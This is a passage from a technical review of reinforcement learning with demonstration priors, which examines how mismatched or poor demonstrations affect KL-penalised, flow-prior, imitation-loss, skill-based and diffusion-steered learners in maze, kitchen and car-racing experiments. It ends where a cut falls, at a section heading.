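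Simpler repairs didn't work. The neural networks in that experiment already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, but Rudner and colleagues explain that a minimum keeps the penalty finite without stopping it from pulling the learner towards poor guesses. Rewarding the clone for higher entropy raised its variance in scattered patches, but not reliably away from the data. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing. Rudner and colleagues also tried a Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails make the pull grow as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². This version did slightly better than plain SAC on Ant but failed to learn the door task.

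Neural alternatives such as ensembles and networks with random dropout were sometimes competitive with the Gaussian process, as on HalfCheetah with 15 demonstrations. They fell further behind when the learner had a single demonstration, while the Gaussian process did just as well with one as with 15. The Gaussian process is slower to run, however. With 15,000 recorded steps, a training epoch on HalfCheetah took about 47 seconds instead of 12.

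The demonstrations in these experiments all showed the right task. The locomotion recordings came from a trained expert, and every door recording ended with the door open. Gaps in the coverage of expert data can therefore cause the failure on their own. A Gaussian process helps with these gaps but can't fix a goal mismatch. Near the kettle recordings, it would correctly predict with low uncertainty that the demonstrator moves the kettle, and the penalty would enforce that movement as strongly as before.

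#### Missing actions in familiar states

A clone can also be too certain in states that the demonstrator did visit. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study clones as starting points for further learning rather than as references. In the simplest case, the clone copies the observed frequencies, so an action that never appears in a recorded state gets zero probability. If the demonstrator takes a valuable action 1 per cent of the time in some state, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 50 recorded visits to that state won't include it.

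They prove that for any margin ε up to 1/8, there are two environments and a demonstrator for which a clone trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of ruling out every policy within ε of the demonstrator's performance. Practising with the clone can't then reveal the missing action, because the clone never tries it. A KL penalty would be infinite for that action, because the clone gives it zero probability.

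Like the Gaussian process, their clone varies its actions more where the recordings are few, because they train it on the range of behaviours that the demonstrator might plausibly have, given the recordings. They prove that this clone performs no worse than an ordinary one before online learning, and they report that online learning is then more efficient on robotic tasks. But the guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If the kettle demonstrator never pulls on the microwave handle, more recordings will make the clone less likely to pull on it, which correctly reflects the demonstrator's behaviour.

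### Demonstrations as advice

Wu and colleagues use demonstrations in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged in principle. They fit a normalizing flow to the recordings, but they use it to score actions instead of to generate them. The score is a potential,

Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε)

where p is the flow's density for the state and action together, c sets the strength of the advice, and ε is a small constant that stops the logarithm from reaching minus infinity. They then change the reward to

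r̃ = r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is potential-based reward shaping. The agent receives a bonus for moving from behaviour that looks unlike the demonstrations to behaviour that looks like them, and pays the bonus back if it moves away again.

When the agent adds up the shaped rewards over an episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with matching discounts. Everything cancels except −Φ at the first step, provided that the discounted potential at the end is negligible. If the potential depended only on the state, this leftover amount would be the same for every action, so it couldn't affect which action is best. Here it also depends on the action, and the optimal shaped Q-value is

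Q̃\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

An agent that maximised Q̃ alone would therefore be biased against the demonstrators' actions. It has to maximise Q̃(s, a) + Φ(s, a) to recover the original best policy, and Wu and colleagues train their actor to do this.

In the two-action example, let Φ be the logarithm of the reference probability, which is about −0.01 for the wrong action and −4.6 for the right one. Before any learning, Q̃ is zero for both, so the agent picks the wrong action. If it tries the right action once and the episode ends there, its shaped reward is 1 + 4.6 = 5.6. Adding back the potential gives 1, compared with 0 for the wrong action. The agent now prefers the right action permanently, whereas a KL penalty with α = 0.5 and the same reference would have limited that action's probability to 7 per cent. The demonstrations determine what the agent tries first, and their influence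 disappears as it learns, without a forgetting schedule.

But the agent has to try the right action at least once. With the narrow bell curve centred on a velocity of 1, c = 1 and a negligible ε, the potential at −1 is 200 lower than at the peak. An actor that follows the gradient of Q̃ + Φ will settle near 1 long before the critic has any evidence about −1. A larger ε reduces this gap, to about 15 if ε is 10⁻⁶, but the potential is then nearly flat for every velocity below about 0.4 and gives no direction to an agent exploring there. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy holds only if the agent estimates Q̃ well and finds the true maximum, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a sharply peaked density can trap learning in a local optimum, and they add a penalty on the slope of the flow's log-density to smooth it.

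Their most relevant test used a simulated robot inserting a peg into a hole on a flat plane. They supplied demonstrations that lifted the peg too high, along with actions that pushed it away from the best route in places the route had to pass through. They compared shaping with TD3+BC, which combines the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 with a cloning loss. Shaping found the best policy with both a flow and a generative adversarial network. TD3+BC was sensitive to the weight of the reward relative to imitation. It settled on a suboptimal policy at a weight of 0.0001 and did much better at 0.01, though they describe the result at 0.01 as optimal in one place and suboptimal in another.

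This supports the claim that shaping tolerates poor demonstrations better than a fixed imitation term does. However, the test had only two spatial dimensions, a fixed starting position and demonstrations that still ended with the peg in the hole. It didn't include demonstrations that never approach the goal, which are harder to overcome than ones that reach it through poor actions.

### What the guarantees assume

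Several mathematical results state how much demonstrations can speed up learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses the KL penalty directly. It considers an agent that clones an expert from N recorded episodes and then learns online under a penalty for leaving the clone. The main assumption is that the expert's expected return is within ε_E of the best possible. The final policy's shortfall is then at most

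ε_E + ε_RL + α·KL(expert ‖ clone)

where ε_RL is the error left by online learning and the divergence is summed over an episode.

The proof uses the fact that the learner could have behaved like the expert, which would have earned a penalised score equal to the expert's return minus the penalty for differing from the clone. The learner comes within ε_RL of the best penalised score, so its own is at most ε_RL lower than the expert's. Because the penalty is never negative, the learner's actual return is at least as high as its penalised score. The result therefore guarantees that the learner does at least roughly as well as the expert, which is valuable only if the expert is good at the online task.

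With a finite number of states S and actions A, the required number of online episodes grows as H⁶S³A²/(Nε²), ignoring logarithms, where H is the episode length, N is the number of demonstrations and ε is the desired accuracy. Doubling the demonstrations therefore halves the bound on online practice. Without demonstrations, the required number also grows as 1/ε², but it is not divided by N.

This rate requires ε_E to be no more than half of ε. If the expert only moves the kettle, ε_E equals the full value of opening the microwave, and the guarantee gives no useful limit on the learner's shortfall. The learner could still succeed, because the guarantee is only an upper bound, but the recommended α makes failure more likely. The paper sets α in proportion to Nε/(SAH), since more recordings make the clone a more accurate copy of the expert and so justify a stronger penalty. With kettle recordings,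 the same rule would hold the arm more tightly to the wrong task as the number of recordings grew.

#### Learners that model the demonstrator's competence

In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) study a learner that allows for a poor demonstrator. The setting is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and K actions whose average rewards are unknown. The demonstrator has a noisy belief about these rewards, with less noise the more knowledgeable it is. It also chooses imperfectly, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × believed reward), where β is its deliberateness. The learner sees the demonstrator's actions and rewards and uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely average rewards. It then uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing a plausible set of average rewards and taking the action that is best under them.

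They bound the average regret over T steps. The main term is

√(T·f₂·(log f₂ + f₁·log(K/f₁)))

where f₂ bounds the expected number of different actions in the demonstrations and f₁ bounds the chance that the best action is missing from them. As the demonstrator becomes perfectly knowledgeable and deliberate, f₂ approaches 1 and the main term approaches zero. The ordinary bound without demonstrations grows as √(TK log K). There is also a remainder proportional to T·f₁, the cost of demonstrations that omit the best action, and f₁ falls exponentially towards a small floor as the number of demonstrations grows.

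If the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct, poor demonstrations do little harm, because Bayes' rule gives them little weight and the ordinary bound still applies. Hao and colleagues also tested incorrect models by giving the learner the wrong values for the demonstrator's knowledge or deliberateness, or by generating the demonstrated actions from a different formula. Performance declined, but the learner still beat both a version that ignored the demonstrations and a version that used only the rewards in them.

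In all these tests the demonstrator's beliefs were centred on the true rewards, so its mistakes were random errors about the right goal. A kettle expert is knowledgeable and deliberate, but about a different reward. The model has no setting for this, and the closest fit for such consistent behaviour is a competent demonstrator of the current task. A correct description would give the expert a low knowledge value, but Hao and colleagues concede that the learner can't reliably estimate knowledge from a single environment, because it has only one set of beliefs to compare with one set of rewards.

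#### When nobody knows how wrong the data are

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that in bandits where the old data include rewards, a learner can't both benefit from good old data and ignore bad old data without being told which it has. Their baseline is UCB, a standard algorithm that uses no old data and picks the action with the highest plausible reward. For each alternative to the best action, UCB's regret grows as log T divided by the gap in average reward between the two.

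The proof compares two situations with identical old data that make action 1 look slightly better than action 2. Action 1 is still slightly better online in the first situation, but action 2 has become slightly better in the second. A learner can substantially beat UCB in the first situation only by rarely trying action 2. That keeps it from noticing the change in the second situation, where its regret grows faster than √T and exceeds UCB's. Unlimited old data wouldn't help, since they would only describe the old conditions more precisely.

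The learner can do better if it is given a bound V(a) on how far each action's average reward may have shifted. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes one optimistic estimate from online data alone and another from all the data, with an allowance for the shift, and uses the lower of the two. If V is small, the old data reduce exploration. If V is infinite, the algorithm becomes ordinary UCB. A bound that is too small removes the protection, because the second estimate may then fall below the true value of a good action. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) also shows that identical data can help in one case and mislead in another, this time for a learner that must identify the best action with a set confidence in as few trials as possible. Its algorithm likewise needs a bound on the bias.

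These results concern worst cases in problems with one state and noisy rewards, so they don't show how often a robot would be misled. In a predictable environment, a single attempt at the neglected action might show how good it is. Still, the argument also applies to demonstrations without rewards, because it depends only on the recordings looking the same in both situations. Recordings of an arm moving a kettle look the same whether the next task is to move the kettle or to open the microwave.

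## Simulation experiments that swap the demonstrated task

The most direct way to test how mismatched demonstrations affect a learner is to change only the demonstrations and keep the online task, the algorithm and the length of training the same. Singh and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2020, and Rietz and colleagues ran a much larger one in 2026. Both used simulators and included learners that could not set the prior aside.

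### Grasping and placing

For their main dataset, Singh and colleagues used scripts to move a simulated arm through 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps each, keeping only those that ended with an object grasped or moved. They then gave the agent eight online tasks with sparse reward: four required lifting an object above a set height, and four required placing one object in or on another.

The mismatch test restricted the recordings used to train the prior. A prior trained only on pick-and-place still worked for grasping, but with a prior trained only on grasping, the success rate for placing was close to zero.

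The scripts explain much of this asymmetry. The pick-and-place script begins by running the grasping script. Once the arm holds the object, the script moves the object above the container and opens the gripper. Pick-and-place recordings therefore contain complete grasps, whereas grasping recordings never show the gripper opening.

The missing gripper-opening action that Singh and colleagues blame may not be the only cause of the failure. A grasping script also doesn't need to carry a held object to a container, so the recordings probably lack this movement too. The sparse reward can't separate the two explanations, because it is zero whether the arm never reaches the container or reaches it and never releases the object. Counting how often the arm held an object above the container would separate them.

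A shortage of data is a less likely cause. Singh and colleagues don't give the sizes of the restricted datasets, but in another test 10,000 unrestricted trajectories worked about as well as 50,000, and even 5,000 were much better than none.

A bigger limitation of the test is that SAC without a prior also made no progress on any of the eight tasks. An agent with the grasping prior did about as badly at placing objects as one with no prior. The result shows that the wrong demonstrations can fail to help, but showing that they do harm requires a task that the agent can learn without them.

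### Four goals in a maze

Rietz and colleagues used such a task, in which a point mass starts near the centre of a simple maze and has to reach one of four goals. The agent observes the mass's position and velocity and chooses a two-dimensional force. An attempt succeeds when the mass comes within 0.5 units of the goal, and otherwise stops after 200 steps. For each goal, they trained an expert policy extensively and recorded 100 episodes from it.

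They then gave an agent the recordings for one goal and rewarded it for reaching another. Three of the learners they compared have no special protection against bad demonstrations:

- SAC from scratch ignores the recordings.
- The flow-prior agent follows PARROT, with SAC choosing latent actions for a frozen flow.
- The imitation-loss agent is SAC with an added loss for departing from the demonstrated actions.

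All three used the same SAC settings, and each experiment had three random seeds.

After 1.5 million steps (about 7,500 attempts, at 200 steps per failed attempt) with demonstrations for the wrong goal, the flow-prior agent had a success rate of 0 per cent and the imitation-loss agent 7 per cent. SAC learned to reach the goals from scratch, so the demonstrations harmed learning in this experiment.

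With recordings for the right goal, the order was reversed. SAC from scratch learned slowest, and the flow-prior agent learned fastest because actions sampled from its prior already solved the task almost optimally. Only the expert's goal differed between the two conditions, while the expertise, the number of episodes and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

#### A reward that is dense in name only

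The maze's reward made it hard to recover from a wrong prior. At each step the agent receives exp(−d) − 1, where d is its straight-line distance from the goal. Rietz and colleagues call this reward dense, but they point out that the exponential is close to zero except very near the goal. Moving from 6 units away to 5 raises the reward by about 0.004, and moving from 10 to 9 raises it by less than 0.0001. Almost everywhere, the agent loses about one point per step until it happens to reach the goal.

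This is close to the worst case for a flow prior. Near the centre of the maze, the recordings show forces that push the mass towards the demonstrated goal, so the flow concentrates on those forces. The Q-values are nearly flat, so they don't steer the latent policy away from those forces. SAC from scratch pushes the mass in many directions and sometimes reaches the right goal by chance. The imitation-loss agent could in principle do the same, but until it finds the goal, the copied actions give it a much clearer training signal than the reward does.

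Demonstrations for the wrong goal also leave parts of the maze poorly covered. An expert that always heads for one goal rarely enters the passages leading to the others, so even if the agent gets into the right passage, its flow has to extrapolate there. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a wrong goal and missing states. Demonstrations that covered the whole maze before ending at the wrong goal would help to separate the two effects.

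In a later experiment, Rietz and colleagues replaced the exponential with the negative distance itself, which rewards every unit of progress equally. They used this reward to compare SAC with their own method, adaptive policy composition (APC), which can bypass its priors. The comparison doesn't show whether a plain flow-prior agent would have escaped the wrong prior with a more helpful reward.

#### Too slow, or unable?

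A limit on the latent action could also explain the 0 per cent. Rietz and colleagues list no such limit, but they say they follow the standard SAC procedure without modification, and standard SAC uses a tanh function to keep each output between −1 and 1. They fit their flows to noise with a variance of 0.2, so if their latent policy also used tanh, each output would stay within 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, standard deviations of the centre of the noise.

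In the earlier joint-velocity example, the flow for this noise was about a = 1 + 0.22z. With z between −1 and 1, the flow can produce only velocities from 0.78 to 1.22, so an agent that needed a velocity of −1 would fail however long it trained. Without a limit on z, the agent might only need more time or a better reward. The maze result is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't establish that an invertible prior is impossible to undo. Rerunning the experiment with the limit explicitly removed would be an easy way to test which explanation is right.

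### Seven tasks in a kitchen

The kitchen experiments use a more complicated robot and a more helpful reward. The seven tasks are opening the microwave, pushing the kettle onto a burner, turning the knob for a top burner, turning the knob for a bottom burner, flipping a light switch, sliding open one cabinet and swinging open another. Pairing each online task with recordings of a different task gives 42 possible combinations. Each run lasts up to a million steps.

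The reward increases steadily as the gripper approaches the target object from any position. The agent can learn from this where to move the gripper, but not how to grip or pull, because the part of the reward based on the door's position doesn't change until the door moves.

#### The microwave

The flow-prior and imitation-loss agents both learned to open the microwave faster than SAC from scratch when the recordings showed that task, and the flow-prior agent was the fastest. With recordings of other tasks, both agents learned much more slowly or failed entirely, depending on the task shown.

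The microwave result is stronger evidence than the maze result that a dense reward doesn't let every learner overcome a bad prior, at least within a million steps. From the first step, the agent received a useful signal about where to move, but it still failed with some of the wrong priors. A dense reward might be enough if it also rewarded intermediate stages such as touching and gripping the handle.

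#### The hinged cabinet

No method learned to open the hinged cabinet without recordings of that task, which suggests that the right demonstrations can make a hard task learnable. SAC from scratch also failed, so this task can't be used to measure how much harm the wrong demonstrations do. The placing tasks in the PARROT experiment have the same limitation.

#### The other five tasks

Rietz and colleagues also used the kettle, the two burner knobs, the light switch and the sliding cabinet as online tasks. From their experiments overall, they conclude that the flow-prior and imitation-loss agents fail on mismatched tasks that APC can solve. Some mismatched recordings were worse than others. How well recordings of one task helped with another could not be predicted from how similar the movements looked, as with the two burner knobs or two hinged doors.

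One possible explanation is that the flow models joint velocities as a function of the state and does not represent actions such as turning a knob or pulling a door. Two doors at different heights can require quite different joint velocities even if the hand appears to make the same movement. Recordings of an unrelated task might therefore be more useful than recordings of a similar one if the arm passes through the right part of the kitchen.

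Researchers could test this with the existing recordings by computing, for each pairing, how probable the expert's actions on the online task are under the flow trained on the other task. If this probability predicted how quickly the agent learned, it would be a better measure of mismatch than visual resemblance. The measure would need to give most weight to the least probable actions, since a single improbable but essential action, such as opening a gripper, can spoil an otherwise suitable prior.

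### Poor driving on the right track

In the car-racing experiment, the goal stays the same but the demonstrations are poor. One human driver made all ten demonstration runs on a fixed track, taking about 30,000 steps in total. The agent observes its position relative to the road, its speed and heading, and the next five points along the centre of the track. It controls steering, acceleration and braking.

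SAC from scratch reached a return of about 900 after roughly 250,000 steps. The flow-prior agent barely improved on the human average of about 250. The imitation-loss agent eventually did better than the human, but the demonstrations slowed its learning considerably.

On average, the human driver covered little more than half a lap, in about three times as many steps as the trained agent needed for a whole one. The simulator's standard reward gives 1,000 points in total for a complete lap and deducts 0.1 for each step, so a return of 900 corresponds to a lap of about 1,000 steps. The human runs averaged about 3,000 steps and so lost 300 points to this deduction. A return of 250 therefore means that the driver collected roughly 550 of the 1,000 points available for covering the track.

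Rietz and colleagues conclude that the suboptimal prior imposes a strict performance ceiling. The results show a plateau, which is surprising. The car earns points for each new piece of track, so driving slightly faster should raise the score immediately, and the agent should be able to improve in small steps. A limit on the latent action would explain the plateau, since the agent could then never accelerate or steer much more sharply than the driver had.

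The plateau may also occur because a faster car enters states the recordings don't cover. The driver's slow runs contain few examples of taking a bend at speed, so the flow has to extrapolate there. The latent policy would then have to learn new corrections just as it started to do well. If so, poor execution and a coverage gap both contribute to the plateau, even though the driver drove the correct track with the correct goal.

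The recordings were still useful, since APC used the same ten runs to reach optimal returns in about 30,000 steps, far sooner than SAC trained from scratch. The problem came from having to act through a model of the driver throughout training.

The table sets the unprotected learners side by side:

| Online task and demonstrations | SAC from scratch | Flow prior | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
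| Maze, right goal | Slowest | Fastest | Faster than SAC |
| Maze, wrong goal | Learned the task | 0% success | 7% success |
| Microwave, its own recordings | Slowest | Fastest | Faster than SAC |
| Microwave, other tasks' recordings | Doesn't use them | Much slower, or failed | Much slower, or failed |
| Hinged cabinet, other tasks' recordings | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Racing, poor human driving | About 900 return | Barely above 250 | Above 250, but slow |

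The flow-prior agent did badly with both wrong-goal and poor demonstrations. The imitation-loss agent coped better with poor driving than with the wrong maze goal. This makes sense, because even a bad driver mostly steers along the road, whereas an expert heading for the wrong goal is misleading from the start. However, the two experiments also differ in their rewards, environments and demonstration sources, so they don't isolate the effect of the type of fault.

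### How far the results can be trusted

Three seeds are a small sample, particularly for judging a single pairing. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would still fail all three runs about one time in eight. Rietz and colleagues used only two seeds for the kettle and the hinged cabinet, and the same agent would fail both runs one time in four. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions about which kitchen recordings helped with which task. The maze average is more reliable because four goals with three seeds each give at least 12 runs, and an agent that succeeded half the time would fail all 12 less than once in 4,000 experiments.

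The experiments use a narrow range of demonstrations. The maze and the kitchen each have one expert dataset per task, and the racing experiment has one driver on one track. Repeating the training with new seeds would show how much the results vary because of randomness in training, but not how they would change with another demonstrator.

Using trained policies as the experts may also have made the wrong-goal results worse than they would be with human data. Extensively trained policies tend to act more consistently than people, so a flow trained on their demonstrations tends to be narrower. This is a guess, because the only human data in these experiments showed the right goal.

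Tuning could also matter, because the best SAC settings for choosing real actions may not be the best for choosing latent ones. Every learner used the same settings, which makes the comparison consistent. But when Q-values are flat, for example, the amount of randomness in SAC largely determines whether the agent ever leaves the demonstrated behaviour. The strong results with matching demonstrations show that the flow-prior agent worked as intended, but other settings might have given it a better chance of overcoming a bad prior.

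### Degrees of mismatch

In the experiments described so far, the demonstrations show either the right task or a different one. Real datasets are more likely to fall somewhere in between, and a few recent experiments vary the demonstrations more gradually.

*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the quality of demonstrations for a drawer-opening task with sparse reward, either by making half of the data random or by adding noise to the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning failed with the half-random data, but TD3+BC learned a good policy from the same data. The full method uses a TD3+BC policy as its reference during online learning, and it reached the same level of reward with both datasets. TD3+BC can discount the random half because it uses rewards to judge the recorded actions. A flow fitted only to states and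 actions doesn't use rewards, so it would learn to reproduce the random actions too.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) comes closer to a graded scale. The experiment divided demonstrations of opening a door, opening a window and pulling a lever into five segments, then sped up or slowed down one or three of them by factors of up to ten. It ranked the altered demonstrations by how much their segment lengths varied and labelled half of them "Low" and half "High" misalignment. This scale measures bad timing rather than a wrong goal. Each level had only three demonstrations per task and type of speed change, with one training seed for each.

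*ExpertGen* varied how much of the workspace the demonstrations covered. Its agent uses reinforcement learning to steer a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. When the demonstrations of lifting a banana covered only the left half, the model's own success rate fell by 30.6 percentage points to 39.2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the agent reached 76.8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the demonstrations covered the whole workspace. If the agent still succeeded every time on the left and the test positions were evenly divided, its success rate on the right was about 54 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make up for much of a coverage gap when the missing states call for similar movements. When the drawer was made stiffer, the model alone did much worse, but after reinforcement learning the agent did almost as well as it had before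 the change.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses demonstrations that pursue the wrong goal, though in imitation learning without online reward. A robot had to sort red blocks into the left bin and blue blocks into the right. The training data combined 50 correct demonstrations with 200 that sorted the blocks the opposite way. The paper scores motion (the share of blocks the robot placed in any bin) separately from logic (the share of placed blocks that were in the correct bin).

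It then varied how much of the diffusion model's training could use the opposite demonstrations. The model learns to remove different amounts of noise, and the low-noise stages mostly determine the fine details of a movement. When the opposite demonstrations were used only in these stages, the robot learned from them how to grasp and place blocks without learning the wrong sorting rule, and both scores were nearly perfect. Demonstrations with the wrong goal still contained useful skills, as did the pick-and-place prior that helped with grasping. The experiment varied how the learner used the wrong demonstrations but kept their number and goal fixed.

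None of these four experiments varies the distance between the demonstrated goal and the online goal for an unprotected agent learning from reward. The maze would be convenient for this, since right-goal and wrong-goal episodes could be mixed in different proportions. The mathematics of the flow suggests that the harm would not grow in proportion to the share of wrong episodes. In the joint-velocity example, when every demonstration is wrong, the density at the needed velocity of −1 is about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the peak. If 1 per cent of the demonstrations showed that velocity with the same spread, and the flow fitted them accurately, the density there would be about a hundredth of the peak. Raising the share from 1 to 50 per cent would increase the density at −1 only another fiftyfold.

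A few episodes that demonstrate the right goal might therefore let an agent find it fairly soon when it otherwise never would. In the maze, these episodes would matter most near the centre, where the routes divide. Farther along the correct route, they would be almost the only recordings, so the flow would guide the agent the rest of the way.

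## Comparisons with skill, combined-flow and diffusion priors

If the failures came only from normalizing flows, engineers could avoid them by modelling the demonstrations differently. The alternatives differ in how much of the action space the agent can still use, but researchers have tested only some of them with mismatched data.

### Flows against variational autoencoders

Singh and colleagues tested two VAEs, which started about as well as their flow but levelled off much earlier. They attribute this difference to the flow's invertibility. The VAE of whole trajectories is weak evidence for that explanation, because its decoder also doesn't take the image as input and it can't respond to what happens during the attempt.

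The VAE of single actions is a better test. Singh and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method for hierarchical imitation, removing its memory of past steps to make the comparison fair. Even so, a VAE usually reproduces its training actions only approximately. Its performance could have plateaued because it lost precision close to the demonstrated actions, so that the arm kept missing some grasps by placing its gripper inaccurately.

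Singh and colleagues also tried the flow in a role that doesn't depend on invertibility. A separate policy acted directly in the environment, and the flow chose the action on randomly chosen steps to help with exploration, with the best results at 90 per cent of steps. This agent made progress on most tasks, but it learned more slowly than PARROT and was unstable on some. Its policy had full control over its actions, so full control can't be the whole reason for PARROT's success.

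The data in these comparisons suited the tasks. With the wrong data, invertibility may help little, because although a VAE might never produce the needed action, a narrow flow might produce it only at an extreme latent action that the agent never finds. Singh and colleagues found that a prior trained on grasping failed at placing, but they report this test only for the flow, so we can't tell from it whether a VAE would have done worse.

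### Skills and corrections

A skill prior models short sequences of actions instead of single ones. Pertsch, Lee and Lim took this approach in SPiRL (2020), and SKiLD (2021) added demonstrations of the new task. A VAE compresses each recorded sequence into a latent vector, and another network learns which latent vectors suit each state. On the new task, the agent picks a latent vector and the decoder turns it into a sequence of actions. SKiLD's sequences are ten steps long, so a 280-step kitchen episode takes 28 decisions, which makes a rare reward easier to find.

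However, the agent loses some control because the decoder, as in other VAEs, may not be able to produce some sequences. If the gripper stays closed at the end of every recorded skill, there may be no latent vector that opens it.

Residual skill policies, which Rana and colleagues proposed in 2022, add a learned correction to the decoded action:

a = g(z; s) + c

Here g is the decoder and c is the correction. If c can't exceed some size δ, the agent can reach exactly the actions within δ of a decoder output. The decoder a = 1 + 0.3·tanh(z) from the earlier example covers joint velocities between 0.7 and 1.3. With δ = 0.2, the agent can reach velocities between 0.5 and 1.5. Reaching −1 would take a δ above 1.7.

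Small corrections can add up over time. If the decoder outputs a velocity of zero, a correction of −0.2 held for five seconds moves the joint back by 1 unit. But if the decoder never outputs less than 0.7, the same correction only slows the joint down. A bounded correction therefore suits a small coverage gap, such as a cup slightly to one side of its position in the recordings, but can't help much with a goal that requires the opposite movement.

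An unlimited correction can produce any action, but the agent has to find the right one by searching around the wrong one. If the corrections start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3 draws in 100,000 will be −2 or lower. This probability is small, but far higher than the 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ under the flow a = 1 + 0.1z. The agent is then much like a prior-free actor that starts near the wrong action.

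### Combining several flows

Yan and colleagues keep the flow but divide the data. Their method, CEIP, needs a large collection of recordings of various tasks as well as a few demonstrations of the online task. It works as follows:

1. Split the large collection into groups. If nobody has labelled the tasks, a clustering algorithm groups the trajectories by their last state, which usually shows what the demonstrator achieved.
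2. Fit a flow to each group, a = exp(cᵢ) ⊙ z + dᵢ, with log-scale cᵢ and shift dᵢ. Optionally, fit one more flow to the demonstrations of the online task.
3. Freeze these flows and train a network to weight them, by maximum likelihood on the demonstrations of the online task.
4. While the agent is acting, find the most similar state in those demonstrations and give the flows the state that came after it as an extra input. (During fitting, the flows received the true next state.)
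5. Train a latent policy on reward, as in PARROT.

The combined flow is

a = (Σ μᵢ exp(cᵢ)) ⊙ z + Σ λᵢdᵢ

The weights μᵢ and λᵢ depend on the state, so the mixture can change during an episode. In one kitchen task, the weight on a flow from the large collection rose towards the end, where the collection's recordings resembled the last subtask. Yan and colleagues keep every μᵢ at or above 10⁻⁴ so that the combined scale stays positive and the combined flow stays invertible.

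CEIP puts no such limit on λᵢ. If a flow centres on a velocity of 1 and the online task needs −1, a weight of −1 moves the centre to −1. But the weights come from demonstrations of the online task and don't respond to reward, so CEIP can make this change only if somebody has already demonstrated the velocity of −1.

The lookup in step 4 can trap the agent. If an action doesn't change the agent's state, the agent retrieves the same next state and may repeat the action. Yan and colleagues therefore penalise states that the agent has already retrieved, along with earlier states in the same demonstration. Without this penalty, the agent's reward didn't grow during training in a simulated office task.

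#### Adding less relevant recordings

Yan and colleagues varied the relevance of the data in a task where a simulated gripper had to learn to reach a goal in an unknown direction. They had 40 trajectories for each of eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and four trajectories towards a goal halfway between two of these directions. They compared versions of CEIP that used flows for the two nearest directions, the four nearest and all eight. More flows gave better results, even though the full set included directions nearly opposite to the goal.

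PARROT, which uses a single flow, worked best when Yan and colleagues hand-picked the two nearest directions and added the four goal trajectories. When they trained it on all eight directions without the goal trajectories, it averaged returns of about −19, −20, −15 and −10 for the four goals. A perfect agent scores about −10, and an agent that never arrives scores −40. CEIP scored about −10 or slightly better for every goal. PARROT's returns varied widely between runs for the first three goals, so the prior probably misled some runs much more than others.

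The extra data were less relevant, but they still showed the gripper reaching for something. A flow for the opposite direction may be useful to CEIP, since a negative shift weight reverses the direction of its centre. Recordings of an unrelated skill would be a harder test. Yan and colleagues warn that a mixture that is too flexible would overfit the few demonstrations of the online task.

### One missing subtask

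A kitchen experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer to the problem of a missing action. The arm had to complete four subtasks in a set order, earning 1 point for each. In each of four settings, the large collection contained no example of one required subtask, while a single demonstration showed the whole sequence. Besides SKiLD, they tested FIST, which combines a skill prior with retrieval but doesn't learn from reward. The table gives average scores out of 4.

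| Missing subtask | Place in sequence | PARROT, large collection only | SKiLD | FIST | CEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | First | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 3.89 |
| Kettle | Second | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 3.92 |
| Top burner | Third | 1.94 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.95 |
| Sliding cabinet | Third | 1.92 | 1.67 | 0.53 | 3.94 |

PARROT completed almost exactly the subtasks that came before the one missing from the demonstrations. It learned well where the demonstrations covered the task and stopped where they did not, rather than performing poorly throughout.

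The cause of the stop is less certain. Yan and colleagues wrote their own version of PARROT with a one-layer flow, which can represent only a single bell curve in each state. They presumably applied their limit of −3 to 3 on latent actions to this version too, so the arm may have been unable to make the missing movements. The subtask may also have been too hard to learn from such a sparse reward in 200,000 steps, with or without a prior. The experiment therefore shows where the prior stopped helping, but not that it did harm.

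SKiLD's scores are even harder to interpret. It trains a second prior on the single demonstration and adds a reward for staying in states that resemble those in the demonstration. It scored only 0.06 and 0.48 in two other settings where the large collection had no deliberate gap, so its failures may not be due to the missing subtask. FIST scored 2.70 and 1.17 in those settings, so the gap may have lowered FIST's scores, although the required sequences also differed.

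CEIP nearly solved the task in every setting, and the extra flow fitted to the single demonstration was crucial. But with automatic clustering, CEIP already scored between 3.41 and 4 before reinforcement learning, which added little. One demonstration was enough to supply the missing subtask, so CEIP didn't have to discover an action that no demonstration contained.

CEIP also depends on the demonstrations matching the conditions in which the agent works. In the office task, which has eight subtasks, CEIP scored 6.33 with the original variation in the objects' starting positions. Doubling this variation cut the score to 4.17, and a fivefold increase cut it to 0.83.

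### Diffusion and flow-matching priors

Diffusion models have become a standard way to clone robot demonstrations. Flow-matching models are similar. They turn noise into an action by following a learned velocity field, rather than by passing it through invertible layers as PARROT does. Both types of model map a given state and initial noise w to a single action, provided the diffusion model adds no further randomness during sampling.

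In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) freeze such a model and train a small policy to choose w, a method they call diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL). As with PARROT, the frozen model becomes part of the environment. *OGPO* (2026) expresses this by writing the next-state probability as P(s′|s, π(s, w)), where π is the frozen model.

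#### Whether steering can reach every action

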